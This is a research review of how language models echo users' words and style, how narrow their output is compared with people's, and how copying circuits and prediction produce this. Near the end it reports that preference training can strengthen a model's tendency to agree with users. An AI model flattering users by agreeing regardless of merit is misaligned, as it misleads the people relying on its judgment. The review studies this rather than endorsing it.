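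| Measure | Nine models | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.13 to 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Readability | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Kind of request | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Formality | −0.02 to 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Overall writing style | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Predictability of the wording | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Word categories | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.08 |
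| Word length | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Subjectivity | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Politeness | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Toxicity | 0.04 to 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Typing errors | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Parts of speech | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Message length | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Punctuation | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Breadth of the grammatical tree | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.21 |
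| Distance between linked words | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Capital letters | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Ending the conversation (F1 score) | 0.02 to 0.21 | 0.60 |

The models did not match users closely on any measure. They did best at predicting the kind of request, and they predicted meaning and readability at least as well as the researchers did. They were clearly worse than the researchers at predicting capital letters and some aspects of grammar. Smaller differences between the models and the researchers mean little, because the researchers' correlations come from only 293 messages.

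The models were also poor at predicting when a user would stop. About 62% of the real users stopped after ChatGPT's first reply, but the models continued the conversation 87% to 99% of the time. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of real endings a model predicted with the share of its predicted endings that were correct. Flipping a coin would have scored 0.55, far higher than any model scored and only slightly lower than the researchers did.

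GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the best open models. Ivey and colleagues also tried the pretrained versions of three models, which did no better on the text measures than the chat-trained versions and often did worse. They suggest that chat training may not be the main obstacle to realistic messages. But this is a weak test, because the prompts were instructions, which pretrained models haven't learned to follow.

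In the largest experiment, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and Mixtral 8x7B continued 100,000 English conversations. Their messages were closer to those of users who wrote politely and made few typing errors, as the models tend to do, and closer in conversations about stories than about programming. In a separate test, the models did no better when they were given up to ten earlier turns. They seem to have kept to a narrow style and matched mainly the users who already wrote that way.

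This is compatible with ChatGPT's high alignment scores because the studies measured different things. A model can repeat every noun in a message full of typing errors and still answer in polished prose. Blevins's score would reflect the repeated nouns, while Ivey's measures would also reflect the lack of typing errors in the reply. A model can over-align with each user's vocabulary and still write to all of them in much the same style.

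Two other studies found a similar lack of variety in simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks in which a user works with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. As a result, the agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they missed much of the range of real behaviour. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths was a first step towards fixing this.

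## How much narrower model output is, and how that is measured

Simulated users write too much alike. Messages can be alike in their words, ideas or conversational moves, and each kind of similarity needs its own measure. Models often concentrate on a few answers, but it is harder to show that their range is narrower than people's, because many researchers never collected human answers to the same prompts.

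### Variety in wording

Tantucci and Sparvoli compared vocabulary using the *type-token ratio*, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "Time is a thief" has a ratio of 1 because no word repeats. "Time is a thief. Time is a river. Time is a weaver" has six different words out of twelve, so its ratio is 0.5. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because every writer keeps reusing words like "is" and "a". One remedy is to average the ratio over a sliding window of 50 words, as *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) does.

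The *distinct n-grams* measure divides the number of different n-word sequences in a text by the total number of n-word sequences. The three sentences above contain nine word pairs, but only five different ones, because "time is" and "is a" repeat. Their score for pairs, called distinct-2, is therefore 5/9, or 0.56. This measure also falls as texts get longer.

Neither measure is much use for judging variety of ideas. Here are three more metaphors:

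- "Time is a river that never turns back."
- "Hours flow past us like water heading for the sea."
- "We drift on a current of minutes, unable to swim upstream."

These three have a type-token ratio of 0.97 and a distinct-2 score of 1, but they all compare time to flowing water. The earlier set scored about half as high on both measures, although it compared time to three different things.

### Variety in content

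To measure variety of ideas, researchers can label the idea in each reply and count the labels. Suppose eight of ten replies compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver. If p is the share of replies with a given idea, the *entropy* of the set is

H = −Σ p ln p

which here is 0.64. Raising e to that power gives the *effective number* of ideas, 1.9. This means the replies are about as varied as if they contained two equally common ideas. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln K for K possible answers, gives a score from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (all answers equally common).

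The *collision probability* is the chance that two replies drawn at random share an idea. If c is the number of replies with a given idea and N is the total, it is

Σ c(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

or (8 × 7)/(10 × 9) = 0.62 in this example. It depends mostly on the commonest answers, whereas entropy is more sensitive to rare ones.

Researchers can measure similarity without labels by using an embedding model, which represents each reply as a vector, as word2vec does for single words. They then average the cosine similarity over all pairs of replies. Suppose two river metaphors typically score 0.85, and two metaphors with different ideas score 0.70. The average for the ten replies is then 0.79. Ten equally similar replies could have the same average, so the average doesn't show whether one idea dominates.

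Researchers also use algorithms to group nearby embeddings into *clusters*, then count the clusters. The count depends heavily on the algorithm. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues applied three algorithms to the same 2,150 metaphors about time and got 42, 5 and 4 clusters (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026).

Embeddings can also become more varied without a clear increase in the number of ideas. Schaeffer's group asked 15 models for metaphors, first with a plain prompt and then with one asking them to answer as "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". The second prompt raised the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, though that increase could be due to chance. But this count may leave out some new ideas, because the model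 that labeled the replies could not classify 20% of the plain ones and about 40% of the poetic ones.

### Moves within a conversation

In *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*, Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025) compared the kinds of turn that people and models produce. They gave Llama 2 13B-chat and Mistral 7B Instruct 30 lines of a Switchboard call and had them write the next one. A classifier then labelled the function, or dialogue act, of each model's line and of the real one.

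| Dialogue act | People | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement without an opinion | 35% | 18% | 18% |
| Opinion | 24% | 36% | 35% |
| Yes-or-no question | 18% | 27% | 29% |
| Acknowledgement, such as "uh-huh" | 12% | 14% | 12% |

The models gave more opinions and asked more questions than people did, but their range of acts was hardly narrower. Across the four acts that made up most turns, the effective number of acts is about 3.7 for people and for both models. The only hint of a narrower range is that all other acts together made up 11% of human turns, but 5% of Llama 2's and 6% of Mistral's.

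These percentages may also come from very few replies. Maitra and colleagues report using 1,000 transcripts, but all the Llama 2 figures match fractions of 22 (18% is 4 out of 22, for example), and all the Mistral figures match fractions of 17. Their accuracy scores for Llama 2 fit the same small counts. If the samples were that small, most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Maitra and colleagues also say that the models produced too few acknowledgements. These figures don't show that, but the near-absence of "uh-huh" from the invented telephone calls supports it.

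Some evidence also comes from newer models. In *Move by Move* (2026), models including versions of GPT, Claude Sonnet and GLM played the clinician in psychotherapy conversations. They used some moves less than human clinicians did, even when working from a framework of clinical moves. With the framework, teaching the client a skill made up at most 2% of moves in the conversations they led.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares sequences of conversational moves, which captures the order that counting single moves misses. One of its measures is the share of a model's sequences that never occur in the human conversations. Another is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The divergence would be high both for a model that only asked questions and for one with a wider range of moves than people, so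 showing that a model is narrower also requires a measure of spread, such as entropy.

### Many replies to the same prompt

The best-known evidence of low diversity comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat and picked 100, such as writing a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Each of 25 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Qwen, answered every request 50 times. The sampling settings excluded the least likely words, which lowers variety somewhat.

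In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

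For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired replies from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. Nearly all these pairs answered different requests, such as one for a motto and one for a description of a phone case, so the low scores show only that replies to different requests differ. Jiang and colleagues describe the figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

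For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues took replies from 43 of the original models and paired those that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. So most of the difference between 0.1 and 0.8 reflects the shared request, along with any style the models have in common.

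Some excess similarity remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all pairs of replies to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. High similarity was therefore two to three times as common as it would be if every reply had a different idea. This comparison sets a demanding standard, since people answering the same request would sometimes have the same idea too.

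The labels for the time metaphors are easier to interpret. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible clusters of these metaphors, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each metaphor compared time to. In 2,150 replies from the original models, 90% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% anything related to weaving. Rivers dominated and each of the others was rare, so the replies were more concentrated than the description of two clusters suggests.

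Fifteen mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave similar results. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 replies. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, partly because some models listed several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, it was 1.9. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer's group tried, so the results for it exaggerate how narrow the models usually are. Across all twelve topics, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study.

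Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar replies to each request came from about 8 different models on average. That number should be 1 if models shared no ideas or style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it should be about 22 if their replies were indistinguishable. The models' replies therefore overlap, but each model still has recognisable tendencies.

None of this shows that models are narrower than people. Comparing time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus, and a crowd of people might well do it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies from online workers, but abandoned the comparison between models and people because they suspected that a language model had written most of the replies.

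### Choosing at random

Some prompts have a known ideal answer distribution, so model answers to them can be assessed without a human baseline. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, such as heads and tails. Half of the 200 items were text and half included an image. Each model answered every item 50 times with its reasoning mode off. The table gives the entropy of the English answers divided by its maximum, so perfectly even choices would score 1.

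| Model | Text items | Image items |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Zheng and colleagues call this concentration *stochastic collapse*. Chance can't explain it, because 50 truly random choices among four options would score about 0.98.

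The text scores are more reliable evidence, because some of the image items didn't call for a purely random choice. One was a drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" over it, and the task was to name the animal. Six of the seven models answered "dog" every time, which is wrong, but a model that answered "cat" every time would also have scored 0.

A model's coin tosses could be close to fair in one language and heavily biased, or all the same, in another. GPT 5.1 called heads in 84% of English tosses but 54% of Chinese ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split evenly between heads and tails in Spanish but gave the same side in every Chinese toss.

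Zheng and colleagues also report that most models chose random four-digit PINs almost uniformly, with scores above 0.87. But fifty answers can contain at most 50 of the 10,000 possible PINs, so their formula can't give a score above ln 50/ln 10,000, or 0.42. They probably divided by a smaller maximum than the formula specifies. If so, the high scores show that the PINs rarely repeated, but not that the models used the whole range. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, kept repeating the same PIN.

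This test compares a model's answers with uniformly random choices, like flips of a fair coin. People asked for a random number also have favourites, so a low score doesn't show that a model is less varied than a person.

### Character names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues used characters' names to measure repetition in stories. Twenty models, including Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrote stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given elements in order. The full collection has 44,782 stories, many of them written with methods for reducing repetition.

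Without such methods, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. The figure was 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A model's most common name typically accounted for more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the top names in all four languages.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues used official registers of names as the human comparison. In French, Leo was the most common name in both the stories and the register, but it made up 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. The collision probability, which is the chance that two people drawn at random share a name, cannot exceed the share of the most common name, so it is at most 0.7% for the register. Among the French characters, Leo alone contributes about 2.8% (0.166 squared).

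Stories by people would be a better comparison than parents' choices of names, because novelists choose names differently. Even so, an author would have to favour one name very strongly to match these models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite *Echoes in AI* (2025), which compared models with human writers directly and found that the writers' plots were seven to nine times as diverse as the models'.

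Measures of wording miss the repeated names almost entirely. The most effective method for varying names cut the collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4%, but changed distinct-2, a measure of wording diversity, by less than 0.01. Counting names from a fixed list of overused ones can also miss the repetition. With each model's 20 most frequent names banned, Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock.

### Survey questions with one "correct" answer

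Surveys allow a more direct comparison with people, because thousands of people have already answered the same questions. For *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu gave 14 psychology surveys to text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model often called GPT-3.5. The surveys came from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated well-known experiments with large groups of people. The model answered each survey about 1,000 times.

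In six of the 14 surveys, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, which ruled out the planned analysis. This is the "correct answer" effect that Mayor and colleagues mention. Park and colleagues, who named it, then tried reversing the order of the options.

| Answer | People in Many Labs 2 | Model | Model, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am conservative" | 23% | over 99% | 0% |
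| Prefers a kiss from a film star to $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Would go to a distant shop for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Would let a supermarket use footage of them in an advert | 54% | over 99% | 92% |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people is permissible | 17% | 0% | under 1% |

Reversing the answer options shows that uniform answers can have different causes. The model's answer to the trolley question stayed the same. Even when the prompt told it to answer as a person with a random age, race, religion and education, it called the push impermissible in all 982 runs. But its political answers depended on the order of the options. In almost every run of both versions, it chose whichever end of the political scale came last, so its answers went from 99.6% strongly conservative to 99.3% strongly liberal. Combining the two versions would make the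 answers look politically varied, but only because the order of the options had changed.

The model's answers varied on other questions. When asked about a long-term goal, it gave answers ranging from learning Spanish to becoming a freelance software developer. On a milder version of the trolley problem, where someone diverts the trolley instead of pushing a man, it called the act permissible in 36% of runs. The effect therefore applies to particular questions, and it was found in a model that is now very old.

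### One person or a population

Answers to the same question can vary because each person is unsure or because different people think differently. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) separated these two causes by using repeated answers to each question. In an earlier experiment, people had picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later picked again. Murthy and colleagues had models answer as 150 simulated people, also twice per word.

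For each word, they measured the difference in colour between a person's own two answers (the internal difference) and between the answers of different people (the population difference). Their diversity score is the average over all the people of

|internal − population| / √2

If each person's two answers differ by 10 units on the colour scale and different people's answers differ by 32, the score is 15.6, close to the human average of 15.82. If both differences are 30, the score is 0 even though the answers vary widely, because the members of the group are interchangeable. In practice such a group would score somewhat above 0, because the gap between one person's two answers varies by chance.

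Murthy and colleagues tested small open models with 7 billion parameters from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 families. They tried to make the output more varied by making word choice more random and by giving each simulated person a race, gender, home town, age and job. None of the models reached the human diversity score, and versions with preference training generally scored lower than those without. Adding unrelated or scrambled sentences to the prompt increased diversity more than adding the personal details did, so the models weren't using those details to produce different people.

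Some individual words were exceptions. For example, people mostly associated "skin" with lighter tones, whereas some models, such as Openchat and Starling, gave a wider range.

In a second test, people and language models judged which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used a statistical model to look for groups of people with similar answers, since separate groups would suggest different versions of a concept. In the human answers, the probability that a concept had more than one version averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few of the language models without preference training reached these levels, and most of the models showed no more variety for politicians than for animals.

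By a simpler measure, the simulated people were as varied as real ones. Two real people gave the same answer about half the time, and two simulated people agreed about as often or less. But the simulated people rarely split into consistent groups, so their disagreements looked more like noise than different ways of thinking.

The same distinction matters for the other studies. A person's two colour choices were usually more alike than the choices of two different people, so 50 answers from one person would probably be less varied than one answer each from 50 people. A model's answers could therefore be less varied than a population's without being more repetitive than one person's. A person asked 50 times would also remember their earlier answers and might try to avoid repeating them, whereas a model generates each sample without seeing the others.

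I think whether to compare a model's output with that of one person or a population depends on how people use the model. Someone simulating a survey needs the variety of a population, including groups of people who think alike. A user who chats with one assistant may prefer it to be as consistent as one person, with the same favourite colour every day. But when millions of users ask the same model for a story or for advice, it takes the place of many writers and advisers, so the fair comparison is again with a population.

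Using several models adds some variety, though it's hard to tell how much. In the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected with the plain prompt, the effective rank averaged 17 within a single model and was 44 for all 15 models together. But the pooled set also had 15 times as many replies, which by itself raises the effective rank.

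## How predicting text from context produces echoing

Pretrained models already copy words and grammar more than people do, so chat training can't be the original cause. Pretraining is a more likely cause. Texts repeat their own words and mostly keep to one style, so a model trained on them learns to predict more of whatever the prompt already contains.

### From prediction to consistency

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word piece). If it gave the actual next token probability p, the penalty is −ln p, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is 4.6 when p is 1% and 0.7 when p is 50%.

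The earlier part of a document makes the rest much easier to guess, partly because documents repeat phrases, such as "the Dursleys" in a Harry Potter novel or "public static void" in a Java program. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) measured this repetition in 41.7 billion tokens of training text. In 31.7% of positions, the token and the one before it had appeared together earlier in the same passage. Counting near-matches, such as "National" with and without a space in front, raised the share to 52.5%.

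Earlier sentences also help predict the style of later ones. Suppose one document in ten is formal and uses the passive in half its sentences, while the other nine use it in 5% of theirs. A good predictor would give the first sentence a 9.5% chance of being passive. If it is passive, the chance that the document is formal rises from 10% to 53%, and the chance that the next sentence is passive rises to 29%. An active first sentence changes much less, raising the chance of another active one from 90.5% to 92.5%. Prediction alone therefore makes features of the prompt more likely to recur in the output, especially unusual ones.

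Blevins and colleagues suggest that models converge on the style of a conversation because they are trained to predict text from context, and point out that many training documents have a single author. They did not test this hypothesis. They did compare each model's first reply with the five turns before it. On most measures, the reply was more like the earlier turns of the speaker whose part the model had taken over than like the partner's, and the same was true of the human replies. Names were an exception, because the models' overlap with the partner's latest turn jumped well above the human level. The main result doesn't quite fit the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which a model would blend the two speakers because both have contributed to the text so far.

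Consistency also can't explain over-alignment by itself. A model that predicted human conversation perfectly, and chose each word with the probability it predicted, would echo as much as people do. Models may echo more than people partly because they apply patterns learned from single-author documents to conversations, where those patterns fit less well.

Language models may also echo more because researchers and developers often make word choice less random than the models' predictions imply. Blevins and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.4. At that setting, if a repeated word has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, the model picks the repeated word 73% of the time. This setting could account for some of the extra repetition they found.

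### Attention heads that copy

Language models move information between tokens through attention heads, components that give weight to earlier tokens and copy information from them. Some of these, called induction heads, continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where a likely next word is "sat". Two heads in different layers of the model work together to predict it:

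1. The head in the earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head gives most weight to a token that followed "cat" before, which is "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" and raises its probability as the next token.

The same steps then make "on", "the" and "mat" more likely. They also work on random sequences of tokens, so the heads apply a general copying rule and don't depend on memorised phrases.

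In a chat, if a user has mentioned Lake Windermere and the reply gets as far as "Lake", an induction head will make "Windermere" more likely to come next. This could help explain why models repeat so many names, but it doesn't explain why the reply mentions the lake at all. Olsson and colleagues propose that similar circuits also match tokens that are alike but not identical, which would explain looser kinds of echoing. Their evidence for the role of induction heads is causal in small models but mostly correlational in large ones.

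Other researchers have since switched off induction heads in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model still predicted them better than chance, but much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

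In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some attention heads copy individual tokens while others copy the meaning of whole words. They tested the pretrained models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Switching off the heads that copy meaning made the models worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but did much less harm to verbatim copying.

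Switching off 32 of the heads that copy tokens led the models to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied. With Llama 2, "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama 3 turned a four-line Python loop into one equivalent line. These are selected examples, and the separation between the two kinds of head was less clear in Pythia, but the examples suggest that a model can still repeat what someone means after it stops copying their words.

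Induction heads do more than copy, so removing them is a crude test of their role in copying. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) removed a few of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing three or more of the strongest induction heads reduced the model's success at recognising simple patterns such as "XHXH" by about 75 percentage points, and removing more heads led to broken output.

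None of these experiments used conversations. They show that models contain circuits that copy from the prompt, but not how much those circuits contribute to over-alignment. A direct test would be to switch the circuits off and compare the model's replies with human replies to the same turns.

### Changing what the model learns from

If models learn to copy from repetitive text, a model that learns nothing from the repetition should copy less. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, HAPAX, they left out the penalty for wrong predictions wherever a pair of tokens appeared again.

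After 5,000 training steps, the models were given a random sequence of tokens followed by most of the same sequence again. The ordinary model predicted the next token correctly 93.7% of the time, and HAPAX 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of positions left out as HAPAX but chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so HAPAX's low score wasn't just the result of learning from fewer tokens.

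HAPAX could still learn from examples in other ways. By the end of training, it did about as well as the ordinary model (19.5% versus 20.6%) on 34 tasks such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". This suggests that models learn verbatim copying from repetitive text, and that they can learn from a prompt without doing much of this copying.

However, the experiment may exaggerate how much of the habit comes from repetition. At the positions that still counted in training, the right answer was never a token that had followed the same word earlier in the passage. Training therefore discouraged HAPAX from copying, whereas a neutral test would only have stopped rewarding it. The model's ability to repeat natural text got worse during training.

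More pretraining can also make a model rely less on copying. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models puzzles with made-up words. In one puzzle, "big" adds the ending "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt shows that "big one zud" is "zud-or-um" and asks for "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

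Six models clearly favored the copied answer, eight favored the right one and three were in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model favored, since Pythia 12B copied while the smaller Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B did not. Early in OLMo 2 7B's pretraining, the closest example influenced the answer more than the requested word "many" did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens, long before the model could solve the puzzles reliably.

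Switching off the attention heads that most favoured the copied answer weakened but did not remove the preference for it, so the tendency to copy doesn't come from just a few heads. Solving the puzzles doesn't prevent echoing in conversation, since the pretrained version of Gemma 3 4B still repeated more of its partner's words than people did.

### Grammar that carries over

Copying tokens can't explain why a model would reuse a construction when all the words are different. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, tested for this effect, called structural priming, in models from the GPT-2 period. They measured how probable a target sentence was after each of two sentences with the same meaning but different grammar. The priming effect is

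log P(target | same structure) − log P(target | other structure)

For example, the target might be "The guest threw the lady the pot". "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken" has the same structure, while "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" has a different one. The effect is positive if the target is more probable after the sentence with the same structure than after the other.

In GPT-2 Large, the sentence with the same structure made the target more probable in 72% of cases for this construction, 81% for passives and 61% for actives, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was stronger when several sentences with the same structure came before the target, and weaker when other sentences came in between. Of the eleven models that Sinclair and colleagues compared, only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL showed priming for all four constructions tested.

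Sinclair and colleagues also tested two older models trained on shuffled sentences and found no notable priming. The consistency account predicts this, because in shuffled text one sentence gives little information about the next. But those two models also had a different architecture, which could be the reason.

In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) tested larger models, including Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, and their chat-tuned versions. More surprising sentences had a stronger priming effect, as they do in people. A verb also had a stronger effect when it appeared in a construction it doesn't usually take. Eberstadt's results for rare grammar rules fit this pattern.

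Prediction would have this effect because an unusual construction is better evidence than a common one of the kind of text it appears in, as in the example of the formal documents. One explanation of the human effect is that people adjust their expectations after each surprise and so gradually learn. A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so any similar adjustment must happen in how it processes the text in its context.

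Experiments on people have found that structural priming doesn't depend on repeating function words, but for the models that Jumelet and colleagues tested, a shared preposition such as "to" was among the strongest predictors of priming. When the two sentences had no words in common, only 26% to 38% of the items showed priming in both directions. Some of the apparent copying of grammar in a model's replies may therefore come from shared words.

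### Irrelevant words that colour the reply

The prompt can also influence a reply that repeats neither its words nor its grammar. Asked to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this *semantic leakage*. In another example, a woman "got cold feet" about speaking and then stayed at home the next day because she had hurt her ankle. The idiom's literal meaning affected the rest of the story.

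Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a version that left out the irrelevant word, such as "He works as a". They checked which completion was closer in meaning to that word. With no leakage, the completion of the full prompt would be closer about half the time. Across 13 GPT and Llama models, it was closer 67% to 78% of the time by their main automatic measure. Two people who judged completions by Llama 3 70B Instruct got 67%, slightly below the 71% to 77% from the automatic measures.

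Leakage also affects longer replies. GPT-4o chose the sea as the setting for a story about a child named Coral, and suggested blueberry pancakes to a user who wanted a recipe to cook in a blue pan. This fits the explanation that models predict text consistent with the context, since a document that mentions coral is more likely than most to mention the sea.

Nobody asked people to complete the same prompts, however, so the study doesn't show that models leak more than people do. A person might also choose a job associated with yellow, assuming that the first sentence was there for a reason. Gonen and colleagues chose words with obvious associations, so leakage is probably less common in ordinary chats.

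Leakage was present in the pretrained Llama models but higher in all five of their chat-tuned versions, and four of these differences were statistically significant. Predicting text can't explain the increase. Gonen and colleagues suspect that chat training favours specific answers over generic ones, and that the model may take the details for those answers from the prompt. For the Llama models, leakage was also highest at temperature zero, where word choice isn't random, which supports the suspicion that low temperatures increase echoing.

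### What limits echoing in people

People also predict what will come next, but they quickly forget exact wording, while a model can use every earlier word that still fits in its input. Kandra and colleagues suggest that this difference could be why GPT-4o's grammar kept adapting over whole conversations. But remembering exact wording doesn't necessarily lead to over-alignment, since they found no more long-term adaptation in GPT-4o than in human telephone calls.

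People's social aims can also work against copying. The Welsh learners broadened their accents to distance themselves from the English questioner, and someone listening to a story murmurs "uh-huh" instead of telling one in return. Models can imitate such behaviour if the text makes it likely, and their replies did resemble the earlier turns of the speaker they were replacing. But a model has no relationship to protect and doesn't get bored of its own phrases. If repeating a word is the most probable continuation, nothing else in the prediction process prevents the repetition.

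### The speech that is missing from training text

Much of the dialogue that models learn from was written or edited. Novelists, screenwriters and journalists editing interviews leave out most of the "uh-huhs", false starts and misunderstandings of real talk. A model trained on few turns consisting only of "uh-huh" is unlikely to produce one. This may explain why such turns were almost absent from the invented telephone calls.

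The same gap could increase echoing indirectly. A full sentence used in place of "uh-huh", which repeats nothing, will probably share words, grammar and topic with the previous turn. A model that always replies in full sentences would therefore score higher for alignment even if it had no special tendency to copy.

But written dialogue doesn't seem to teach models to match style excessively. Blevins and colleagues compared nine categories of function words in film scripts, and characters matched the previous turn more than a random line did only in their use of auxiliary verbs. Earlier research also found less convergence in film dialogue than in real exchanges on Twitter. If models had simply learned to talk like film characters, they should match their partners' function words less than people do.

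Training on more real speech may not solve the problem either. When Kamoi's group trained models on real conversations, the models became too repetitive.

### What prediction can and can't explain

If predicting text causes echoing, models should echo before any chat training, and pretrained models do. Recent text should also have the most influence, at least if nearby text is the best guide to what comes next. The results for priming and names support this, but for other features, a speaker's own earlier turns can matter more than the partner's latest turn.

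Predicting text from context doesn't explain frequent agreement well. People arguing online often repeat an opponent's words in order to reject them, and a model that had learned to continue such arguments would disagree as readily as it agreed. If a user writes "Homework is a waste of time", then "Homework is not a waste of time" echoes the user as closely as "Yes, homework is a waste of time". Explaining why a chat assistant would favour the second reply requires looking at what its later training rewarded.

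The account also doesn't explain why chat-tuned models write longer replies than pretrained ones. A model that matched the style of the conversation would tend to answer a short message with a short one. Whatever makes replies longer also contributes to the echoing that users see.

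## How preference training rewards agreement

Suppose a user writes "Homework is a waste of time" and a chat model drafts two replies, one agreeing and one objecting. In preference training, people choose between such replies. If they choose the agreeing one even slightly more often, training can turn that slight preference into a strong tendency to agree.

Raters and reward models seem to favor agreement on some prompts, and preference training can strengthen a model's tendency to agree. However, in small open models whose developers released a version from each training stage, most of the agreement was present before preference training began, so preference training probably isn't its main source in those models.

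### From comparisons to a reward

Most developers fit the reward model's scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

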